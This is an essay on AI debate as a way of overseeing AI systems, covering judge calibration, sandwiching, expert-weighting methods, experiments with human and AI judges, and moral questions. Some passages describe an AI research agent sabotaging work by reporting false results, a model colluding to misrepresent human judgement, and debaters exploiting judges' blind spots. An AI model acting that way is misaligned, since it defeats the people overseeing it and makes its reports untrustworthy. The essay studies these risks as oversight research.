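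Another option is to let both debaters use extra words in exchange for a points deduction, at the same rate for each. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and every additional 100 words deducts 0.02 points. If 300 more words would raise the honest debater's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, that debater gains 0.20 points on average and loses 0.06. A dishonest debater with a one-line case has little reason to use more words. The deduction would not stop a dishonest debater who wins by overwhelming the judge with detail, because the extra words would also gain that debater more points than they lose.

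A further check is to run the debate twice and give the extra space to a different side each time.

| "Yes" has more space | "No" has more space | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" wins | "Yes" wins | The extra space does not decide the verdict |
| "Yes" wins | "No" wins | The judge follows whoever has more space |
| "No" wins | "Yes" wins | A longer case gives the opponent more to attack |

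Each version would need several debates, since a single verdict could be luck. Organisers could accept an answer only if the same side wins in both versions. They would also have to try longer limits and see whether the verdict changes, because the test can't detect a case that needs more space than either version allows.

### Extra space on a moral question

It isn't clear which side of the mere addition argument needs more words, because that depends on whether the judge starts with the premises or by picturing Z. Setting word limits by the form of the claim doesn't settle this. The defender must support three premises and the opponent must defeat only one, which suggests giving the defender three times the space. But an opponent who sets a critical level must also justify it and defend its awkward implications.

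Suppose the opponent keeps losing 300-word debates. Someone who thinks B is worse than A will conclude that the opponent has a good case that needs more room, and will want to raise the opponent's limit to 900 words. Someone who accepts the argument will think the opponent is losing because the case is bad. In the fire-door example, the organisers can find out which explanation is right by inspecting the doors. Here they would have to decide whether B is worse than A before they could tell whether the limit was unfair, so giving one side extra space is itself a moral choice.

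Equal limits aren't neutral either, because a short debate favours a case with a few strong points, as in the example of the unsigned letter. Suppose a family is deciding whether an elderly mother should move into a care home. "She has asked to stay in her own house" takes one sentence. The case for moving may consist of many smaller considerations about falls, missed medicine, loneliness and her daughter's health. A 50-word limit therefore favours the theory that one person's wishes settle the matter. Raising it to 1,000 words gives more weight to the theory that every consideration counts a little.

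Running the debate both ways is still useful because nobody has to know the answer first. If the defender of B wins with more space but loses with less, the organisers can report that the verdict depends on the allocation and give no answer. If the defender wins both ways, the organisers have ruled out one source of unfairness, though the judge may still have started with the wrong question.

Letting the critic agree is also harder to justify for the mere addition argument. On programming problems, it helped when the critic was measurably better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, but nobody can measure whether a critic is better than the judge at assessing this argument. If the proposer and the critic are copies of a model that accepts the argument, the judge may never hear the case against it. Assigning someone to oppose it would at least ensure that the judge heard the objection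 about Mozart, and would not necessarily mean asking for a lie, since informed people hold both views.

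## Calibrating judges on questions with known answers

In the fire-door example, organisers can settle the question by inspecting the doors. To calibrate a judge, organisers run debates on questions like this, whose answers are known, and record how the judge goes wrong. They then use that record to interpret the judge's verdicts on questions that nobody can check.

### Turning win rates into a correction

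The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose known-answer questions that resemble the real ones.
2. Label one side of each question as harder to argue, using a rule that doesn't depend on which side is right. The harder side might be the one that needs more sub-claims, or the one the judge rejected before the debate.
3. Run the debates, making sure that the harder side is right in some and wrong in others.
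4. Record how often the harder side wins when it is right and how often it wins when it is wrong.
5. Use these two rates to train the judge, change the protocol or reweight later verdicts.

Suppose the harder side wins 60% of debates when it is right and 10% when it is wrong. The organisers think that each side of a real question is equally likely to be right. In 200 debates, they should expect these results:

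| | Harder side wins | Easier side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Harder side is right | 60 | 40 |
| Easier side is right | 10 | 90 |

The harder side is right in 60 of the 70 debates it wins (86%), while the easier side is right in only 90 of the 130 it wins (69%). Someone who knew only that the judge was right in 150 of the 200 debates would put both figures at 75%.

If the organisers start from even odds, this correction changes how far they trust a verdict but doesn't reverse it. It can reverse a verdict if they have other evidence for the harder side. If that evidence made the harder side 80% likely to be right before the debate, it would still be 64% likely after losing. The correction can also break a tie between two judges who disagree about the same debate. Starting from even odds, the harder side is then 73% likely to be right if the judges' errors are independent.

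The same two rates show whether a change to the protocol has helped. Suppose a longer word limit raises the harder side's win rate to 80% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. The judge is still right only 75% of the time, because the change helped that side as much when it was wrong as when it was right. The debates look much fairer only because the harder side now wins 55% of them instead of 35%. Organisers should look for changes that widen the gap between the two rates, rather than ones that bring each side's overall win rate closer to 50%.

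Estimating the rates takes many debates. If the organisers run 50 in which the harder side is wrong and it wins five, its true win rate in such debates could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. Even if the 60% figure were exact, the chance that the harder side is right when it wins could then be anywhere from 74% to 93%. With 500 such debates and the same observed win rate, that range would narrow to 82–89%.

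A larger sample can't fix a mismatch between the test questions and the real ones. Known-answer questions are likely to be easier, since someone has already settled them. The table again assumes even starting odds and shows what happens to the correction if the judge does worse on the real questions.

| Harder side wins when right | Harder side wins when wrong | Harder side is right if it wins | Easier side is right if it wins |
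|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (test questions) | 10% | 86% | 69% |
| 45% | 15% | 75% | 61% |
| 30% | 20% | 60% | 53% |
| 20% | 25% | 44% | 48% |

In the third row, organisers who rely on the test results will report 86% confidence in verdicts when only 60% is justified. In the last row, the judge does worse than a coin toss, and organisers could not tell this from the verdicts alone.

### Sandwiching

AI researchers already use known answers to test methods of supervision. In an experimental design called *sandwiching*, non-experts try to get reliable answers from an AI system that knows more than they do but less than a group of experts. The experts take no part until the end, when they check how well the non-experts did. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) takes the idea from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. One of its examples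 asks whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

Bowman and colleagues first tested ordinary conversation with a chatbot, not debate. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's help, and published answers stood in for the experts. On difficult exam questions, people alone got 57% right, the model got at most 66%, and people using the model got 75%. On questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to read, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. The researchers excluded one unusually strong participant from each group of five because the design requires non-experts who don't outperform the model.

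The experiment also gives some evidence about training judges. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Yet their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the questions. A hundred varied questions may be too few to learn from, but showing people their mistakes evidently doesn't guarantee quick improvement.

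Judges have also made errors after longer training. In a talk on *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), Samuel Bowman described the New York University experiment with human debaters as an intensive effort that lasted several months, yet judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions. Bowman suspects that careful judges can eventually unlearn any particular fallacy if someone keeps pointing it out, but says that debate can't be relied on if some blind spots survive all training.

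Bowman described a plan to train judges extensively in fields where researchers can check the answers, then have them judge debates in harder and less familiar fields. Bowman called it "a big open question" whether the training carries over. Sandwiching can't fully answer that question because the experts have to know more than the AI system, which limits the experiments to questions that somebody can already answer.

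### Seed questions

Risk analysts have dealt with a similar problem since the 1980s. They often need numbers that nobody can yet measure, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt, and have to ask experts who disagree. In Roger Cooke's method, the Classical Model, analysts mix the real questions with *seed questions*, whose answers they know or will soon learn. They then weight each expert's answers to the real questions by how well that expert did on the seed questions.

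Experts usually answer with a range, such as one they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. An expert who gives ten such ranges should miss about once. If seven of the ten miss, either the expert is overconfident or an event with about a 1 in 110,000 chance has happened. The method multiplies a score for this kind of accuracy by a score for how informative the ranges are, so an expert can't do well just by giving enormous ranges.

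Colson and Cooke (2017) point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that engineers tend to misread "calibration" as adjusting an expert's answers, the way one would adjust a faulty scale. The analysts leave the answers unchanged and only decide how much each expert counts. Debate organisers could use either approach, correcting a judge's verdicts using the two win rates or giving more votes to judges with better records.

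Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, reviewed 49 studies with 516 experts, only 133 of whom passed a conventional test of statistical accuracy. To see whether weighting experts by performance helped, they set the weights using about 80% of the seed questions, which have known answers, and tested them on the rest. Performance-weighted panels scored better than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. The improvement came from narrower, more informative ranges, though the performance-weighted panels were somewhat less statistically accurate.

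The weights can be unstable when there are few seed questions. In one study of ice sheets, the analysts recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 of their 16 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight ranged from none to all of the weight depending on which questions were included. Junior participants can also receive most of the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions, and two surgical residents received 93% of the weight.

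The choice of questions matters as much as their number. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* requires seed questions to be closely related to the real ones. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the answer to an ideal seed question is unknown when the experts reply but becomes known later. Such questions would suit AI debate especially well, because neither the debaters nor an AI judge could have memorised the answers during training.

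Cooke's method has the same gap as judge calibration. Colson and Cooke note that analysts rarely observe the true answers to the questions they care about, which is why they need experts. The 42 successes therefore show that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others, but not directly that it predicts performance on the questions analysts care about.

### Human judges who start with the wrong answer

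Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent experiment on judges' prior beliefs, with 507 human judges in five conditions. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each judge first chose between two specific statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market, or funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. The judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy in a consultancy, and chose again.

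| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The main result, the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from 92 of the 507 judges and is statistically significant (p = 0.028). Most of the gain came from judges who held a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while accuracy among judges whose general belief was true rose from 62% to 70%.

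The size of the effect is less certain. The 92 judges happened to start well below 50%, which left more room for improvement, and their final accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing. Two other groups also read a debate on the question they had answered, before discussing it. Their gains of 11 and 4 points were not significant. Across all three groups, the 324 judges went from about 48% correct to 59%, which is probably a better estimate of debate's effect.

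The 80 judges who tried consultancy gained no accuracy, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Among the 92 judges who read a debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68. So organisers can't calibrate a judge's confidence under one protocol and assume the calibration holds under another.

Combining judges' verdicts improved accuracy more than having judges discuss them with other people. Carro and colleagues sorted judges into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Discussion left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2%. Each person judged only one debate, so the researchers couldn't weight votes by past accuracy, as Cooke's method does.

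In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, and the judge could question them.

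| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The 15.2 points that the paper's abstract reports for mainstream judges is debate's lead over consultancy, and about half of that lead comes from consultancy making these judges less accurate. When a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge stayed right only 39.5% of the time. Among sceptics, debate's lead over consultancy was 4.7 points, which was not significant.

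The two groups were almost equally accurate before the debates, so being sceptical about COVID-19 in general did not usually mean being wrong about these particular claims. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people who disagree with each other, but it is a weaker test of whether debate can help people whose worldview strongly inclines them to the wrong answer.

### A correction from real verdicts

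Both experiments recorded the judge's answer before the debate, so the correction described above can be applied to their results, treating the answer the judge first rejected as the harder side. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Carro and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answer won when it was right | 58 of 167 (35%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
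| Rejected answer won when it was wrong | 25 of 157 (16%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Judges who switched ended up right | 58 of 83 (70%) | 74 of 117 (63%) |
| Judges who didn't switch were right | 132 of 241 (55%) | 240 of 331 (73%) |

In the last two rows, judges who changed their minds were more reliable than other judges in one experiment but less reliable on the COVID-19 claims. Judges of the COVID-19 claims were already right 63% of the time before the debate, so a judge who switched was more often giving up a correct answer.

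Starting from even odds removes this difference. If the judge switches, the new answer is then 69% likely to be right in the experiment by Carro and colleagues and 75% likely in the other. If the judge keeps the first answer, it is 56% and 61% likely to be right, respectively. A switch is therefore the stronger evidence in both experiments, so organisers should record the two win rates separately. A judge's overall accuracy depends on how often the first opinion was right, which may be quite different on the real questions.

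These are averages over many people, and the same 68 people supplied all 448 verdicts on the COVID-19 claims. An individual judge's rates could be very different.

### AI judges and confident verdicts

AI judges need their own calibration. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several other models hardly changed. Organisers could have used questions with known answers to reject Gemma as a judge before relying on it for anything important.

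The high starting scores suggest another difficulty, which is that the models had probably seen many of the facts in training, whereas this kind of test needs judges who don't already know the answers. To get around this, the researchers instructed some models to hold a true or a false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debates and 8% after. The instructions may partly explain that result, since the researchers told the model both to argue from its assigned perspective and to revise it when given good reasons.

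Panels of AI judges didn't reliably solve the problem. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. Forcing three copies of the same model to agree reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58% to 64%, in panels of seven that mixed different models and assigned personalities.

Judges' confidence can help organisers decide which verdicts to use. In a pooled sample from Carro and colleagues, 61.3% of all human verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 27.6% of the verdicts. A verdict given with a confidence of 85 or more should therefore count as about 75% likely to be right, not 85%.

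Other experiments also found overconfidence. In the tests by Bowman and colleagues, when a group's combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on the stories. Rahman and colleagues measured the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the result, where lower is better. The average was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so judges' stated confidence was only slightly better than that after a debate, and worse after a consultancy.

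It is still unclear how far a result carries over to new questions. Carro and colleagues had 89 judges read one debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. After reading about the supersonic ban, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question asked before the debate. The researchers see this as a sign that the benefit transfers, because accuracy was about the same as after an ordinary debate. But this accuracy was not significantly better than guessing, and the two formats could plausibly differ by as much as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

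Calibration depends on a judge's pattern of mistakes staying the same from one topic to the next, and none of these experiments tested that. Even a clear result would have shown only that learning one fact about supersonic aircraft helps people infer another.

### Settled moral questions

Moral questions have no answer key, but almost everyone now agrees on a few answers, such as that slavery is wrong. To test a judge, organisers could have one debater condemn slavery and another defend it, and check that the judge sides with the first.

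The accepted side of these questions is now also the easier side to argue, so a judge who simply follows prevailing opinion would get every one right. Calibration requires two rates: how often the judge decides correctly when the harder side is wrong, and how often when it is right. This test can measure only the first, but the organisers most need to know the second, which would show how often the judge recognises a moral truth that is hard to argue for.

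The debates may also be of poor quality. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to defend their assigned positions, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up arguing for the same one. A model told to defend slavery might argue less well than it could, and its defeat would then be weak evidence of how a competent advocate would do.

One substitute is to find judges from a time when the answer we now accept was still the harder one to argue. Historical records show how legislators voted after hearing the case against slavery, but many of them had a financial interest in it, and nobody paired speakers of equal skill. A developer could instead train a language model only on texts written before, say, 1750, and have it judge a debate between modern systems. Telling a current model to judge as a person of that time would be cheaper. However, when Rahman and colleagues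 gave AI judges the demographic details and beliefs of real participants, the judges agreed with those participants' post-debate verdicts only 66% of the time, no more often than models without the details.

A period-limited model would have its own biases, since the surviving texts come mostly from people with schooling and access to a printer, and very few come from enslaved people. The test could also reward a model for being easily won over by unfamiliar ideas. Such a model would come to condemn slavery, but it might accept any other unfamiliar idea just as readily. The organisers would therefore need cases in which a new moral view was mistaken, such as compulsory sterilisation, which many educated people came to support in the early twentieth century and few defend now. History offers only a limited number of such reversals, and with a dozen cases, a measured win rate of 60% could be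 off by almost 30 points.

Another substitute is to test judges on the factual parts of moral disputes. A debate about whether a government should make people wear masks depends partly on how well masks work, and Rahman and colleagues have shown that judges can be tested on such claims even when opinion is divided. Organisers can use these tests to find out whether a judge's politics distorts the verdicts, and correct for it. But the judge must still weigh protection against personal freedom, and judging the factual claims accurately is no evidence that the judge can do this well. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarised topics because they often have no objective answer to measure accuracy against.

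Questions with planted logical errors are closer to moral reasoning itself. The organisers take a valid moral argument, remove or alter one step in some copies, and have the debaters argue about whether the conclusion follows. The repeated version of the mere addition argument, for example, reaches Z only if any two of the populations are comparable, so the organisers can state that assumption in some copies and leave it out of others.

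Many judges will find it harder to accept that an argument is valid when they dislike its conclusion, so the debater defending its validity has the harder side. The organisers can make that side right by using a valid argument, or wrong by planting an error in it. They can then measure how often the harder side wins in each case, using as many arguments as they need for a large enough sample. Including both welcome and repugnant conclusions would show how much of the judges' error comes from disliking the conclusion.

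If "it follows" wins 60% of these debates when the argument is valid and 10% when it isn't, then, again starting from even odds, a win in a new debate makes the argument 86% likely to be valid. That figure applies only to validity. A judge could spot every planted error and still be wrong about whether adding people at a level of 40 makes an outcome worse. The test is therefore most useful for screening out judges, since a judge who can't tell whether an unwelcome conclusion follows is unlikely to judge the premises reliably.

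## When the final question is a moral judgement

However much a protocol shortens an argument, someone has to answer the small question at the end. In the contract example, it is whether clause 3,127 is ambiguous. In a debate about the mere addition argument, it might be whether adding ten people at a level of 40 makes A+ worse than A. For both questions, the theorems assume that the judgement oracle is right, or right on average.

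### The assumption of good human input

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what developers would have to show before relying on this assumption. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Debate is supposed to train the agent to be honest. One condition is "good human input", meaning that people's answers must reward correct claims reliably enough on the kinds of questions they are asked.

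The safety case compares debate with an ideal process that would take far too much work to run. In that process, the debaters write out every possible argument and counterargument, and people judge every line of debate. A real debate follows only one line but should reach the same result. If people's judgements are wrong, even a perfect protocol will reproduce their mistakes.

Random mistakes matter little because they should average out over many debates, but systematic mistakes, which many people make in the same direction, do not average out. The table shows how often a majority vote is right if the judges vote independently and each has the same chance of being right.

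| Chance that each judge is right | 1 judge | 9 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 40%, because the question misleads most people | 40% | 27% | 2% |

Debaters can make this worse by looking for questions that mislead people. Even if a judge is right about 990 of the 1,000 small questions that a debate could reach, a dishonest debater may be able to steer the debate to one of the other ten.

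The developers would need evidence that people's answers are not systematically wrong too often, and that the same is true of the AI model that imitates those people during training. They could test people's answers with trial debates in mathematics, but judges who do well there may do badly elsewhere. Where nobody knows the answers, the developers could look for known biases, but they would miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be. The main worry about the imitating model is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

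The safety case describes good human input as one of its hardest parts, even though it covers only questions about AI research and excludes value judgements. It says moral and emotional biases are likely to be less common in that field. Anyone who wants to use debate for moral questions therefore has to say what would make a moral answer correct, and then separately defend the assumption that human input is good.

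### A premise that is true whatever anyone thinks

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks about them. The first premise of the mere addition argument is that adding good lives does not make an outcome worse. On the realist view, all the judges could be wrong about this premise, just as they could all be wrong about the iceberg.

*Evolutionary debunking arguments* give a reason to worry about shared moral errors. They start from the idea that natural selection favoured moral reactions that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those reactions were correct. People may find A+ acceptable partly because evolution made them fond of children. But evolution may also have made people protective of existing group members, which could explain why others resist adding strangers.

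Dale and Saad write in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that technical proposals for aligning AI often assume that human preferences are the right target. If people's preferences contain a shared moral error, a system that learns to match them will presumably learn the error too.

An honest debater could warn the judge about such a bias, but the opponent could make a similar argument against the opposite reaction. A judge who distrusted both reactions might have little basis for a decision.

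Realists can be more optimistic than this. People have corrected widely shared moral errors before, partly through argument, and two well-informed debaters might speed that up. But the organisers could not directly check how often judges are right about premises like this one, because they would already need to know which premises are true.

### What a judge would accept after reflection

On another view, the right answer is what a person would say if someone helped them avoid their biases, gave them access to all the world's knowledge and let them think for as long as they liked. Irving and Askell (2019) adopt this definition in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They leave open whether anything is objectively good, and say that this sense of "good" is not yet available as a target for training AI.

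A judge's error is then the gap between the answer they give now and the one they would give after that reflection. Organisers can measure part of this gap without knowing the right answer. For example, they could ask 200 people about the first premise immediately and another 200 after a week of reading and discussion. If 85% of the first group accept it but only 60% of the second do, quick answers are a poor guide to slower ones. The organisers would still have to choose the reading, and a one-sided list could produce the same drop.

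This view also rules out one kind of shared error. If everyone would still accept the first premise after unlimited, unbiased reflection, the premise is correct. Realists object that reflection doesn't make a premise correct, and that careful reflection is valuable only if it tends to lead to the truth.

But reflection may not lead everyone to the same answer. Philosophers still disagree about population ethics after decades of work. Irving and Askell expect that even after ideal reflection, individuals and cultures will still have some disagreements about what is good. The first premise could then be right for one judge and wrong for another.

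Even one person may not have a single answer. Irving and Askell cite the economist Robert Sugden's warning against picturing people as perfectly rational beings trapped inside a faulty psychology. If Sugden is right, removing a judge's biases may not reveal a consistent set of values. The same judge might accept the premise after reading Huemer first but reject it after starting with Parfit's description of Z.

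The debate may also change what the judge values. In a 2026 workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues say that human values depend on context and change over time, and ask how talking to AI systems affects them. Suppose a debater describes the happy childhood of one of the extra people in A+, and the judge then accepts the premise. The story may have helped the judge understand what a good life is worth, or it may have distracted them from everything else. To know whether the new answer is better, the organisers would need to distinguish reflection from persuasion, which is hard without taking a side on the moral question.

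### Revising a premise because of its conclusion

Irving and Askell call the result of ideal reflection "reflective equilibrium". In moral philosophy, the term usually refers to a method that John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

1. Start with your *considered judgements*, the moral convictions you hold confidently when you are calm and have nothing to gain.
2. Look for general principles that fit them.
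3. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, revise whichever you have less reason to keep.
4. Continue until your principles and judgements fit together.

Norman Daniels developed a broader version, *wide reflective equilibrium*, in which people also consider background theories, such as those about what a person is or what role morality plays in society, and all beliefs always remain open to revision.

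Under this method, a judge can accept the first premise, find out where it leads, and then reject it. This can be reasonable. Barnes similarly doubted the argument about the two water pipes because of what it implied, before anyone had found the faulty step.

Two judges who start with the same opinions can also revise them differently. Because the three premises and the claim that B is worse than A cannot all be true, consistent probabilities for the four claims add up to at most 300%.

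| Claim | Both judges at first | Judge 1 after reflection | Judge 2 after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding good lives does not make an outcome worse | 85% | 32% | 85% |
| B is better than A+ | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| "Better than" is transitive | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| B is worse than A | 80% | 80% | 27% |
| Total | 353% | 300% | 300% |

Judge 1 trusts the direct comparison of A and B and gives up most of their confidence in the first premise. Judge 2 trusts the premises and gives up most of their confidence that B is worse. Each judge's views are now consistent. If a debate had narrowed to the first premise before either judge noticed the conflict, both would have put it at 85%, and the organisers would have recorded agreement.

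Reflective equilibrium poses a problem for the idea of a judgement oracle. The theorems assume that the question alone fixes the oracle's answer, or at least the probability of each answer. In reflective equilibrium, the answer also depends on what else the judge has considered, so the judge can't settle the final question in isolation.

The organisers could include the other claims in the question. This is easier for the mere addition argument, because its four claims fit on a page and the judge can say which one to give up. But a judge who gives up the first premise by setting a critical level above zero must also consider what that level implies about adding miserable people. Wide reflective equilibrium may also involve theories about persons and the purpose of morality. The protocols save human time only because the last question is small, and each added claim or theory makes it larger.

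Critics, including the philosopher Peter Singer, object that the method gives too much weight to the convictions people happen to start with, so someone could end up with a consistent set of prejudices. Defenders reply that background theories can expose a prejudice, and that no scientific belief is entirely safe from revision either.

Realists can accept this method as a way of discovering moral facts, and others can see it as a description of the reflection that makes an answer right. Both would have reason to doubt a judge's verdict on the first premise if the judge had never seen the rest of the argument.

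### Debates without correct answers

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested debate on questions that have no answer key. They started with 250 questions that were mostly moral scenarios and 50 on matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. One scenario asked whether a student should search the internet for answers during an online exam. Another asked whether a scientist should continue a project that the military would probably use for mass destruction.

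The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, leaving 145. Each side had three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose personality conflicted with the model's own belief, then let the model choose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above revenge would hear that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes. All four models switched sides much more often than when they received no description. The two OpenAI models switched more often in debates, and the other two switched more often in consultancy.

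This matters for training, where debaters can learn what their judges like. If the debaters know that a judge finds Z repugnant, both may open by rejecting the first premise, and the judge will never hear it defended. Organisers could assign the sides or hide the judge's identity, though hiding it would not stop the debaters from learning opinions that most judges share.

When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the time. The same group used simultaneous turns in 2026 because of the judge's preference for the second speaker.

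All four models were also more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because they count defending something you don't believe as lying. But the original claim by Irving and colleagues is about truth, and a sincere debater can be wrong. If the models believe the first premise and it is false, they will argue more persuasively for the wrong side.

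Sincere debaters may have an advantage because their side is easier to argue, not because they believe it. Nearly any model will believe that the student shouldn't cheat, and the judge probably believes it too. Making every model argue both sides allows a fair comparison between models, but it doesn't separate the effect of a debater's belief from the effect of having an easier case. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were debating, which supports this explanation. A better test would use questions on which the two debaters disagree and the judge doesn't favour either answer beforehand.

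The fictional personalities may also have distorted the comparison. The real judge was instructed to be objective, but debaters in the sequential debates were instructed to convince the fictional judge. An argument written for a vindictive judge may work less well on an objective one, and these personalities always conflicted with a debater's belief.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare individual arguments without telling it which ones their author believed. It usually preferred the arguments that went against the author's belief, rating them as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort, which in people often leads to more elaborate stories, but they say it is unclear whether this applies to AI. An unpopular position may also need a fuller defence. Either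 way, organisers should decide whether judges should choose the better-argued side or the side they think is right, since the two instructions can produce different winners.

An experiment like this can still show that verdicts are unreliable, for example if they change with the speaking order, but not that a stable verdict is correct or that debate brings a judge closer to a moral truth.

Other recent work on moral debate between models also uses practical dilemmas. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) takes its cases from *Am I the Asshole?*, an online forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) uses model-written dilemmas, 40% about personal relationships and 30% about everyday etiquette, such as tipping. People can often decide such cases without settling a general principle, so good results on them would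 be weak evidence that judges can assess the first premise.

### Systematic error and diverse juries

A jury is one proposed remedy for systematic error. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda Irving posted in August 2025, lists "moral blind spots" among the flaws that could distort training, along with limited attention and faulty reasoning. It asks whether organisers could reduce this distortion by pooling several people's answers, giving more weight to confident or well-calibrated people, or letting people discuss a question first.

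When a debater learns to exploit a judge's flaws, researchers call it *judge hacking*. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in a 2026 paper on recursive debate that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might help but a jury whose members share a bias would not.

Suppose a debate could end at any of 1,000 questions, and each judge is systematically wrong about 100 of them.

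| Jury | Questions on which the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Any number of judges with the same blind spots | 100 |
| 3 judges with unrelated blind spots | About 28 |
| 9 judges with unrelated blind spots | About 1 |

A diverse jury helps a great deal, but the dishonest debater needs only one question that the jury gets wrong. Real people's blind spots also overlap, especially if they grew up in the same society. Organisers therefore need to test a jury on the questions a dishonest debater would choose, as well as on a random sample.

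Discussion can undo some of the benefit. In their 2026 experiment on factual questions, Carro and colleagues also formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold a false general belief. Judges in the minority after a debate changed their answers during discussion 25.1% of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

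In panels of identical models that did not have to agree, minority judges with the true general belief gave up the correct answer more often than minority judges with the false belief adopted it.

| Panel | Right minority judges who gave up the correct answer | Wrong minority judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 varied models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
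| 7 varied models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Varied panels reversed the pattern, but their difference from identical panels was statistically significant only with seven judges. The varied panels mixed both models and assigned personalities, so it is unclear which helped. A majority can easily share a moral blind spot that only one or two judges notice, so it makes sense to record every judge's vote before the discussion begins.

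### Who sits on a moral jury

On a factual question, changing the jurors can change the verdict but not the right answer. Organisers choose diverse jurors in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. On a moral question, jurors may disagree because they have different values, and a majority vote then partly measures how many jurors with each set of values were chosen.

Suppose 60% of people in one country accept the first premise, and 40% in another. If the debate changes nobody's mind, a random jury of nine will accept it 73% of the time in the first country and 27% in the second. A realist will say that most people in one of the countries are wrong, but the votes don't show which country. Someone who thinks the right answer depends on what people would accept after reflection may say that both countries are right, or that neither has reflected enough.

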